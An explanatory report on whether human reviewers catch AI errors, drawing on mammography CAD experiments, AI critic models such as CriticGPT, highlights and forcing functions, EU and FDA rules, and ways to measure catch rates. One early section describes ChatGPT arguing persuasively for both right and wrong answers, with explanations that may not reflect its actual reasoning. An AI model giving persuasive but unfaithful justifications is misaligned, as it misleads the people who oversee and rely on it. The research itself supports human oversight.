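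References to the original material can save time and help people verify. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met legal requirements, such as a correct address for the debtor. With an AI assistant that cited its evidence, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. These averages can't show whether people noticed when the assistant was wrong.

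*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring a justification on whether it helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It also notes that several remedies have made people accept fewer wrong answers without making them better at judging when to trust the AI.

### Why a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones

A language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process requires an explanation to describe how the model reached its answer. Developers also often train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a model's explanation as an argument for its answer.

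To create the material for each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, in a separate prompt, why the wrong answer was correct. It argued for both. If a model can argue for either answer on request, its argument is not good evidence of how it would choose between them.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for decisions about individual answers. A valid route through a maze is valid however the AI found it, and a quotation from a reliable source supports a claim even if the model never used it. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer can't verify the answer and has to judge the AI's reasoning instead, because the written reasons may be plausible but unfaithful, like some heatmaps.

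### Highlighted passages

Some systems highlight the parts of an answer where the model's uncertainty is high, so that people can check those and skip the rest. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments with highlights and verbal expressions of uncertainty found that only some kinds help people rely on a model appropriately.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, describes the risk that users may assume someone has checked the text without highlights, when nobody has. One common way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the claim looks certain and gets no highlight. This is similar to mammography software failing to mark a cancer, because an unmarked area can make people search less carefully.

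Other systems highlight what supports an answer. *HoT* (2025) presents a method for making a model highlight key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In one experiment, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading problem was correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
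| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct judgements, AI right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgements, AI wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students about a quarter faster and raised their accuracy on correct answers by six points, but lowered their catch rate by 17 points. If the two groups were about the same size, the published spread in the students' scores suggests that the fall in catch rate is too large to be chance, while the gain on correct answers could easily be chance. If both estimates are accurate, highlights would improve average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 75% of the time.

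This drop is much larger than the five-point drop that explanations caused among Kim's participants. The students could solve many of these problems themselves and caught 72% of the errors without highlights, so their detection rate had further to fall.

*VArify* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

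### Critiques from a second model

In a critique, a second model looks for faults in the first one's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) was an influential early test. It used a critic called CriticGPT, which was trained to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. Each comment quoted a piece of the code and described a problem with it. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs so that they would know where at least some of the errors were.

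CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the libraries involved.

Other contractors started with reviews that contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. On bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's code, these contractors missed fewer serious problems than those working without CriticGPT. They also reported more false or trivial problems than contractors working without it, but fewer than CriticGPT alone, so they evidently rejected some of its false alarms and accepted others.

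The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, and contractors added their own comments less often than they kept or deleted CriticGPT's. This suggests that they found few of the problems it had missed. To tell whether the critique made contractors worse at finding those problems, one would need to compare how many they found with and without it. The code was also short, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

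CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who saw no critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Part of this gap must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and part may come from persuasion.

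In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to decide whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. A second model, the critic, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people, and separated the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the critic was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time.

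| Shown to the human checkers | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The full critique helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. Quotations alone gave about half the benefit without the harm. This fits the account based on how much effort checking takes, because a quotation saves people the search but leaves the judgement to them. The model may also have found good evidence but misread it, in which case people could do better by ignoring its verdict. The opposing arguments did no harm, but people may have ignored them.

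These benefits didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the full critique with a confidence score now reduced overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences. The account predicts that aids will matter less as a task gets easier, but it doesn't obviously predict harm. Perhaps the checkers had become better than the AI on these sentences but still gave its verdict too much weight.

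### Radiology residents and written risk estimates

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast imaging cases. ChatGPT wrote each case as a report describing the patient and the findings, and two radiologists checked it. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Every resident saw some estimates that agreed with the radiologists' assessment and some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

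| Correct choice of next step | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers | 92% | 48% |
| Early-stage residents, benign cases | 76% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced residents, cancers | 88% | 96% |
| Advanced residents, benign cases | 96% | 92% |

Wrong estimates seem to have had little effect on the advanced residents, who could probably assess most of the cases themselves. Early-stage residents did much worse when the estimate was too low for a cancer or too high for a benign finding. Inexperienced readers in the mammography and brain-scan experiments were similarly vulnerable to false alarms.

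Nobody read the cases without an estimate, so the 32-point gap for early-stage residents combines the benefit of correct estimates with the harm of wrong ones. The benefit may have been considerable. Even with correct estimates, these residents put only 44% of the cancers in a suitable BI-RADS category, but they chose the correct next step for 92%.

Reduced search can't explain the errors as it might on a mammogram, because the reports already described the findings. The residents were also more confident in right estimates than in wrong ones, with median ratings of 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when the estimate was wrong and they had still chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they followed the AI to the wrong next step 19.4% of the time. Some had apparently assessed the findings correctly but deferred to the AI on the decision that affected the patient's care.

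The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had ten residents and each figure for cancers or benign cases came from 25 readings. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and smaller errors might have been harder to notice.

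## Which changes to the display or the reading order help reviewers catch errors?

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has the best support, although the measured benefit for experts is small. Showing marks only on request has made mammogram readers more accurate on average, but it is unclear whether they caught more of the cancers the software missed. Most changes seem to help reviewers reject misplaced marks more than they help them find cancers the software left unmarked.

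### Reading first, marks second

If readers search the whole image before any marks appear, the marks can't draw their attention away from unmarked areas, and the readers have their own answer to compare with the machine's. American radiologists who use computer-aided detection (CAD) have to work in this order.

A 2022 University of Warwick experiment tested when to show red boxes like those Kunar and colleagues had used. Twenty participants without medical training looked at 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer. In one session, any box appeared with the image from the start. In the other, participants answered first, then saw the image again with any box and confirmed or changed their answer. They missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms didn't differ significantly.

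The improvement came mainly from cancers with a box in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, people who had answered first missed more of them (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their initial judgement. Miss rates did not differ significantly for cancers without a box, which most closely match cancers that screening software misses entirely.

The eight-point gain may also be smaller over the whole set. Cancers with a correct box were three times as common as those with a misplaced box, and three times as common as those with no box. If the two averages weight these three groups equally, misses fell by only about three points overall.

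It isn't clear why people did better. Their second answers took about half a second, too little for a thorough new search. The researchers suspect that participants who had found nothing took a box, even a misplaced one, as a sign that they had overlooked something. The experiment asked only whether there was a cancer, not where, so anyone who switched to "yes" for that reason was marked correct without finding the cancer. But switching for that reason should also have caused more false alarms on normal images with a box, and it apparently didn't.

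This order may make readers search less carefully, because they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this on 52 non-experts, who looked for clusters of calcium specks in artificial images. Before the marks appeared, participants covered less of the image than they did when they expected no marks. But they found unmarked targets about as often in both conditions (p = 0.38), possibly because they looked over the image again after the marks appeared.

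The lighter first search therefore did no measurable harm. But it suggests that studies may overstate the benefit of marks if they use readers' first answers as the unaided baseline, as some early CAD studies did.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores from the start, while the other eight gave provisional answers before seeing them. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

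| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Both differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, answering first would improve average accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

The evidence that reading order changed the AI's influence is stronger. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should have looked much alike. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. For radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, the figures were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points, so the flag seems to have had about half as much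 influence on them.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly used it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first didn't noticeably lengthen the task.

Giving a first answer doesn't always protect reviewers this well. In Milan, radiologists without heatmaps abandoned a correct first reading in about a third of the altered cases.

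*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which describes two experiments with a legal task, reports that judgements people made before seeing incorrect AI support were closer to the testimony than judgements made after seeing it. This shows that seeing wrong advice first makes judgements worse. However, the better judgements were not people's final ones, so an organisation would get the full benefit of asking for a judgement before showing advice only if it kept that judgement and gave it some weight.

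The "safety net" alert in the German PRAIM study is a more selective version of this order. It appeared after a radiologist had read an examination as normal, so it could lead the radiologist to add a recall but not to drop one. Eisemann and colleagues report that accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and more than a third of the women recalled had cancer. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on the small number of examinations with an alert, about three times as long as on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

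The alert helps the radiologist catch their own misses but not the software's. If both miss a cancer, no alert appears, and the radiologist could take that as reassurance.

### Other ways to make people think first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps, such as giving an answer first, that interrupt a quick decision and make people reason about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compares answering first with two other such steps in an online experiment with 199 lay people. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions.

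Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | All questions | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, click or wait | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the rate at which people caught AI errors, but recovered only about half of what people had lost by seeing the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have used correct suggestions less. Their accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, as calculated from the averages.

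The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from one another. Delay or extra effort may therefore matter as much as committing to an answer, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary display. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies these methods to AI-assisted writing, describes the same tradeoff, in which the steps that reduce overreliance most tend to frustrate people, and too much friction can lower their performance or trust. In screening, a 30-second wait could also double the reading time for the Dutch radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment, adding about 90 hours a year.

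A more radical option is to hide the model's answer from reviewers. Xu and colleagues found that participants gained mainly on questions the model got right. They also tested a version in which people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. There the imbalance did not appear, as one would expect if the displayed answers caused the overreliance, but the analysis covered only 122 questions.

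### Marks on request

If marks stay hidden until the reader asks for them, the reader sees fewer false marks and does the initial search without being influenced by any. The Warwick researchers tested a simple version in which participants answered first and then chose whether to see the boxes.

When reviewers had to ask for the boxes, they did so on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. People who don't realize they have missed something have little reason to ask. Reviewers missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The difference in missed cancers wasn't significant when the box was misplaced or absent.

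*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that shows CAD results only at the locations readers select. When a reader clicks on a suspicious spot, the software outlines any CAD finding there in a colour from yellow to red and adds a malignancy score.

Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms tested the workstation on 120 Dutch cases, 40 of which contained a cancer the original readers had missed. The table gives average sensitivity at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. For the last column, the researchers used a formula to combine each reader's score with CAD's.

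| Cancers found | Unaided | CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was significant (p = 0.012), and average reading time rose by only about a second. But most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists got worse. The radiologists would have done slightly better if the formula had weighted CAD's output for them, though four people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this.

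Readers benefited because they tended to click in useful places. On average, they clicked on 36 of the 41 regions where CAD had correctly found a cancer, but only half of its 546 false findings. Checking CAD by clicking should help mainly with decision errors, and it can't help with a cancer the reader never looks at.

In a follow-up, nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms, once with ordinary CAD marks and once with marks shown only on request. A measure of accuracy at low false-alarm rates rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009), but ordinary marks didn't improve it. This is good evidence that hiding most of the marks can make the same software more useful to experts. However, the unaided score apparently came from what readers recorded just before they turned on the ordinary marks, so it may be lower because they searched less carefully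 at that stage.

In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) found that showing marks on request did not significantly change sensitivity or false alarms among about 40 non-experts searching artificial images. Sensitivity was 67.3% unaided and 65.7% with the marks.

Their results also suggest a risk, because a missing mark may be more reassuring when the reader has clicked to check for one. When participants clicked on a place and no mark appeared, they typically reported a target there only about 1% of the time. They were usually right, since most of these places had no target. But the software left a tenth of the targets unmarked, and anyone who clicked on one of those was in effect told that no target was there.

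The workstation test included seven cancers that CAD had missed, but the published accuracy figures combine them with the rest, so they can't show whether readers dismissed those cancers more often after clicking on them and seeing nothing.

### Graded marks

A graded mark uses colour, size or a score to show how strong a warning is, so readers can give stronger warnings more weight. An ordinary mark looks the same whether the software's confidence score barely crossed the threshold or was close to certainty.

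Researchers compared the two types of mark in three laboratory experiments, each with 12 to 15 non-experts. Participants looked for a reddish cluster of dots among bluish ones, with help from a simulated CAD system. They told targets from distractors better with graded marks, and the advantage was similar when targets were rarer. The advantage remained when only items above a threshold got a graded mark, which is roughly how region scores work in mammography software. The researchers describe the effects as modest, and they measured overall accuracy, not the catch rate.

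In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the size of the mark showed the grade. Screening readers used CAD to reread the mammograms of 315 women with cancer and 861 without. They were more likely to recall women with cancerous masses when the marks were larger, and the same was true of women without cancer. Larger marks may have made readers more suspicious, or they may have fallen on spots that looked more suspicious anyway.

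The experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues suggests that readers may trust a score even when it is uninformative. Each mark had a score from 1 to 100, but the researchers drew the scores for false marks at random from the same distribution as those for true marks, so a high score was no evidence that a mark was true. Participants still accepted high-scoring marks more often, whether true or false.

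In a second experiment, the researchers added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. People spent longer on images with high scores and raised more false alarms on them, but their overall sensitivity didn't improve significantly. Graded marks probably help only if the software's errors tend to get low scores. A high score may make an error harder to catch than if the mark had no grade.

### Warnings that the machine makes mistakes

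Warnings are easy to add, but a mild one doesn't seem to work. In a 2023 experiment at Warwick, 40 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms marked with red boxes. Beforehand, half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could cause them to miss one. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

The researchers then strengthened the message for 40 new participants. They told half to use the boxes, and told the other half that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. When a box was in the wrong place, the second group missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03). They missed no more of the correctly boxed cancers, presumably because a red box attracts attention even when people try to ignore it.

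This message didn't significantly affect misses on images without a box. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cancers in 10% of the images instead of 50%, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. That is discouraging for screening, where cancers are much rarer.

The comparison may also exaggerate the warning's effect, because no group received neutral instructions. Part of the difference could come from telling the other participants to rely on the boxes. A hospital also can't easily tell radiologists to ignore software it bought to help them, so realistic warnings would be closer to the mild one, like the warning on CAD's label.

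### Boxes and records on chest X-rays

Bernstein and colleagues tested two changes on radiologists reading 90 chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. One was drawing a box around the suspicious region, and the other was telling the radiologists that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. People may be less willing to contradict an AI if a record of the disagreement could later count against them.

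Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had partly guessed the study's purpose. The other five read the X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The "AI" was a sham whose results the researchers had chosen. The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays where the "AI" was wrong.

| | No AI | AI result kept, no box | AI result deleted, no box | AI result kept, with box |
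|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded CT scans recommended (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Deleting the AI's result had a small effect. Unneeded recommendations fell significantly (p = 0.03), but missed cancers did not (p = 0.13). The researchers varied the order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions, so practice is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The threat of legal consequences was imaginary, so the effect could be larger in a real hospital. But a hospital that deleted the results would have no record of where its radiologists disagreed with the AI.

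The box appears to have helped more with cancers the software missed (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the software drew a box only on X-rays it classified as abnormal, so the four missed cancers never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays classified as normal.

A simpler explanation is practice, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each X-ray three times. With five radiologists and four cancers, the improvement also amounts to only two or three readings. Even with the boxes, they missed far more of these cancers than they had without any AI.

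### Moving the threshold

Lowering the software's threshold for a mark means it misses fewer cancers but produces more false alarms. The change doesn't make reviewers more likely to catch the cancers the software still misses.

For example, take 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. Suppose a strict setting marks 80% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women, while a lenient one marks 95% and 20%. Suppose also that readers catch 40% of the cancers the software misses and dismiss 90% of its false alarms.

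| Invented numbers | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software misses | 12 | 3 |
| Of these, cancers the reader also misses | 7 | 2 |
| Healthy women the software marks | 497 | 1,988 |
| Of these, women the reader recalls | 50 | 199 |

The lenient setting catches about five more cancers but causes about 150 more unnecessary recalls, provided readers treat each mark as they did before. If the additional false marks led readers to dismiss another 10% of the 57 correctly marked cancers, they would miss about six more cancers, erasing the benefit. This is a realistic concern because Nishikawa and colleagues recorded readers dismissing CAD marks. In one of the dot experiments, people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between a strict and a lenient setting with the same rates.

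Reviewers may correct a larger share of errors and still reach less accurate final decisions, as happened in a 2026 breast-screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. An AI replaced the first human reader, and a second reader then reviewed the case. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because its threshold produced too many false alarms, which left the second readers with more errors to correct.

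In PRAIM's AI group, the software used two thresholds to tag 59% of examinations as normal and limit its alerts to the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists got no advice on the remaining 39% or so, where its predictions were least certain. This should spare them much of its least reliable advice, but it doesn't protect them when the software confidently tags a cancer as normal.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

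The table ranks the remedies by how well the experiments support them as ways to catch a machine's errors.

| Remedy | Who tested it | Effect when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answering before seeing the advice | Lay people and veterinary radiologists | Usually less influence from wrong advice; small, uncertain gain for experts |
| 2. Marks on request | Screening radiologists and non-experts | Fewer false marks seen; effect on missed cancers unknown |
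| 3. Strong warnings | Non-experts | Fewer false alarms in two experiments, fewer misses in one |
| 4. Deleting the AI's result | Five radiologists | Slightly fewer false alarms |
| 5. Boxes around suspicious regions | The same five radiologists | Fewer misses, possibly because of practice |
| 6. Graded marks | Non-experts and screening readers | No clear benefit; high scores can make false marks more persuasive |

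Threshold choice isn't in the ranking because it changes which errors the machine makes, not how well people catch them. The order of the second and third remedies is debatable. Marks on request have the better evidence from experts, but it concerns average accuracy. The experiments on warnings measured the machine's errors directly, but only with untrained participants.

Cancers the software doesn't mark remain the hardest problem. Neither answering first nor a strong warning significantly reduced these misses at Warwick, and the apparent improvement with boxes on chest X-rays is based on four cancers. Where two people read each mammogram, one of them could work without the software, so that the absence of a mark couldn't reassure them. The pair would lose some of the software's help with the cancers it does find, and none of these experiments tested whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

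## How can a hospital or regulator tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

A single hospital can hardly tell from its routine results whether its readers catch the software's errors, because good software misses too few cancers to measure this. A regulator or national screening programme has a better chance. It could show readers cancers that the software missed, with and without the software's output, and count how many of the patients they would recall for further tests. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on decision-support software calls for this test.

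### What the rules assume about reviewers

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text), the company that provides a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* (European Commission) separately requires a hospital that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

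These duties concern what reviewers know and can do, not how many errors they catch. A hospital could have trained readers, a notice about automation bias and a working override button, and still have a low catch rate. In the Warwick experiments, a mild warning about misleading boxes made little difference to people's errors, so awareness alone is weak evidence that reviewers are protected. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce and concludes that the Act, with its focus on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

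Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of mammography software. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

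The article may never apply to medical devices in its present form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to reinstate some of them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the pending revision of the EU's device rules to settle the question (*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

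Under the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency does not regulate software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must enable clinicians to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA argues that automation bias gets worse when clinicians are short of time, so software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't made clear which decisions count as urgent.

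Mammography overlays fail the first criterion because software that analyzes a medical image is always a regulated device. A program that takes only text as input might be exempt from regulation if it met the other criteria, since the FDA counts even a summary such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" as ordinary medical information.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and by having the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. It says some developers may also need to run usability tests. This guidance assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will use it to form their own judgement. The experiments on explanations give reason to doubt that, since people often accepted wrong answers even when shown explanations for them.

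### Why the usual figures don't measure the catch rate

Several figures that hospitals already collect don't show whether readers notice the software's errors, though they may seem to. To see why, suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 6 per 1,000 have cancer, and the software finds 90% of the cancers. The table compares the two catch rates that Taib and colleagues measured, 71% without AI and 39% with it. It assumes that readers recall 95% of the cancers the software marks.

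| Illustrative numbers | Catch rate 71% | Catch rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marks | 540 | 540 |
| Of these, cancers readers recall | 513 | 513 |
| Cancers the software misses | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, cancers readers recall | 43 | 23 |
| All cancers recalled | 556 (93%) | 536 (89%) |

The catch rate falls by almost half, but overall sensitivity falls by only about three percentage points. That drop would disappear if the display also helped readers recall 20 more of the 540 marked cancers, raising their sensitivity on those from 95% to just under 99%. The better average accuracy that Gommers and colleagues recorded with AI could therefore occur with either a high or a low catch rate.

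Agreement between readers and the software is even less informative. The two columns differ by 20 decisions in 100,000, so the agreement rate would change by only 0.02 percentage points. A reader who always followed the software would agree with it perfectly and catch none of its errors. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that a reader is catching errors either, because the reader may be rejecting correct advice, as the London arbiters sometimes did.

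A log of overrides is easy to keep, but it contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line every time they overrule the model or it overrules them, and says that after a year the record will show where the tool fails in their department. It could well reveal, for example, that the software performs poorly for women who have had surgery.

To calculate how often its readers catch cancers that the software missed, a hospital needs to count the cancers that both the software and its readers missed, as well as the ones its readers caught. Suppose two hospitals each log 43 cancers that their readers recalled against the software's advice. If the software missed 60 cancers at the first hospital and 110 at the second, the catch rates are 72% and 39%, even though both logs show 43 catches.

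Some of those cancers are found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening. A hospital could then check whether the software had marked them on the earlier mammograms. This takes a long time. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for screening readers, says that even ordinary audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. The hospital would also have to decide which cancers were visible at the time, since most interval cancers were not.

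### How many women would it take?

Suppose a programme wants to know whether a new display has reduced the catch rate from 50% to 30%. It randomly assigns women to screening with or without the display, and runs the software in the background for the second group so that it knows which cancers the software missed there too. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of model misses needed in each group:

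*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive result at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With catch rates of 50% and 30%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90

The model misses a cancer in only 6 of every 10,000 women (0.006 × 0.10), so each group needs about 150,000 women to include 90 misses. The next table gives the numbers for other catch rates and for a better model.

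| Illustrative catch rates | Model misses per group | Women per group if the model finds 90% | Women per group if it finds 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% and 39% | 34 | 57,000 | 190,000 |
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 50% and 40% | 384 | 640,000 | 2.1 million |

MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, so at the 90% rate it would have had around 32 model misses in each. That is nearly enough to detect a change as large as the one in Nottingham, but far too few to detect a smaller one. A radiologist who reads 11,000 mammograms a year, like those in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, would see about seven model misses a year and need almost 14 years to see 90. As the software improves, it will miss fewer cancers, which will make it harder to measure how people respond to its misses.

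The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the outcome for one missed cancer doesn't help predict the outcome for the next. That is roughly true if each cancer belongs to a different woman and many readers share the work, but not if ten readers all assess the same 14 cancers, as in Nottingham, because they will all tend to miss a faint one.

A standard correction divides the number of readings by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of readers per cancer and *r* is the correlation between their answers. If *r* were 0.3, the 140 readings would provide only as much information as about 38 independent ones. Readers also differ in how readily they recall women, which reduces the information further.

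A test needs fewer cancers if each one is read both with and without the display. Suppose the reader catches 25% of the cancers only without the display and 5% only with it, so the catch rate again falls by 20 points. About 56 cancers, each read twice, would then be enough, compared with 180 in two separate groups. But a woman in routine screening gets one set of readings, so this design requires a collection of past cases.

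### Planting cases with known answers

Instead of waiting for errors, organizers can plant them by adding seeded cases, whose answers they already know, to the cases that reviewers read. British breast screening has used such cases for more than 30 years in a scheme called Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening (PERFORMS). Every breast screening reader in the UK has to take part, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023) in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, a collection of conference abstracts. The scheme offers a new set of 60 cases twice a year.

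The organizers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose difficult mammograms from screening centres around the country. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that they outline each cancer using the biopsy's pathology report. Readers view the images on their own centre's system and enter the location of anything suspicious on a website. Recording locations prevents readers from getting credit for recalling a woman with cancer when they had only noticed a harmless spot.

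Among 452 English readers, cancer detection rates in PERFORMS correlated only weakly (0.18) with detection rates in real screening. Chance must weaken the correlation somewhat, because each reader sees few real cancers. Readers with unusually poor PERFORMS scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the rest, so the scheme can identify at least some weak readers.

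To measure catch rates, the organizers would need cancers that the software has missed, and ordinary sets don't contain many. In 2022, researchers ran Lunit's software on cases equivalent to two full sets, according to AuntMinnie. At the developer's suggested threshold, it found 84% of the 70 breasts with cancer and missed about 11. Hundreds of people had read the same cases, but there were too few cases for the researchers to show that the software and the readers were equivalent.

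The cancers that the software misses also change with its settings. In that test, it marked one cancer at a threshold of 2.91 but not at 3.06. A screening programme would therefore have to rerun its seeded cases through each new version of the software and replace the old overlays, or it would be testing readers on errors that the software no longer makes.

A more basic problem with seeding is that it makes cancer common. About a third of the cases in a PERFORMS set show cancer, compared with well under 1% in screening. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so catch rates from a test set are probably too high. It is harder to predict how seeding affects the gap between reading with and without the software. In the Stockholm experiment, radiologists seem to have been quick to recall women because cancer was so common, and less quick when they used the AI, which would exaggerate the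 gap.

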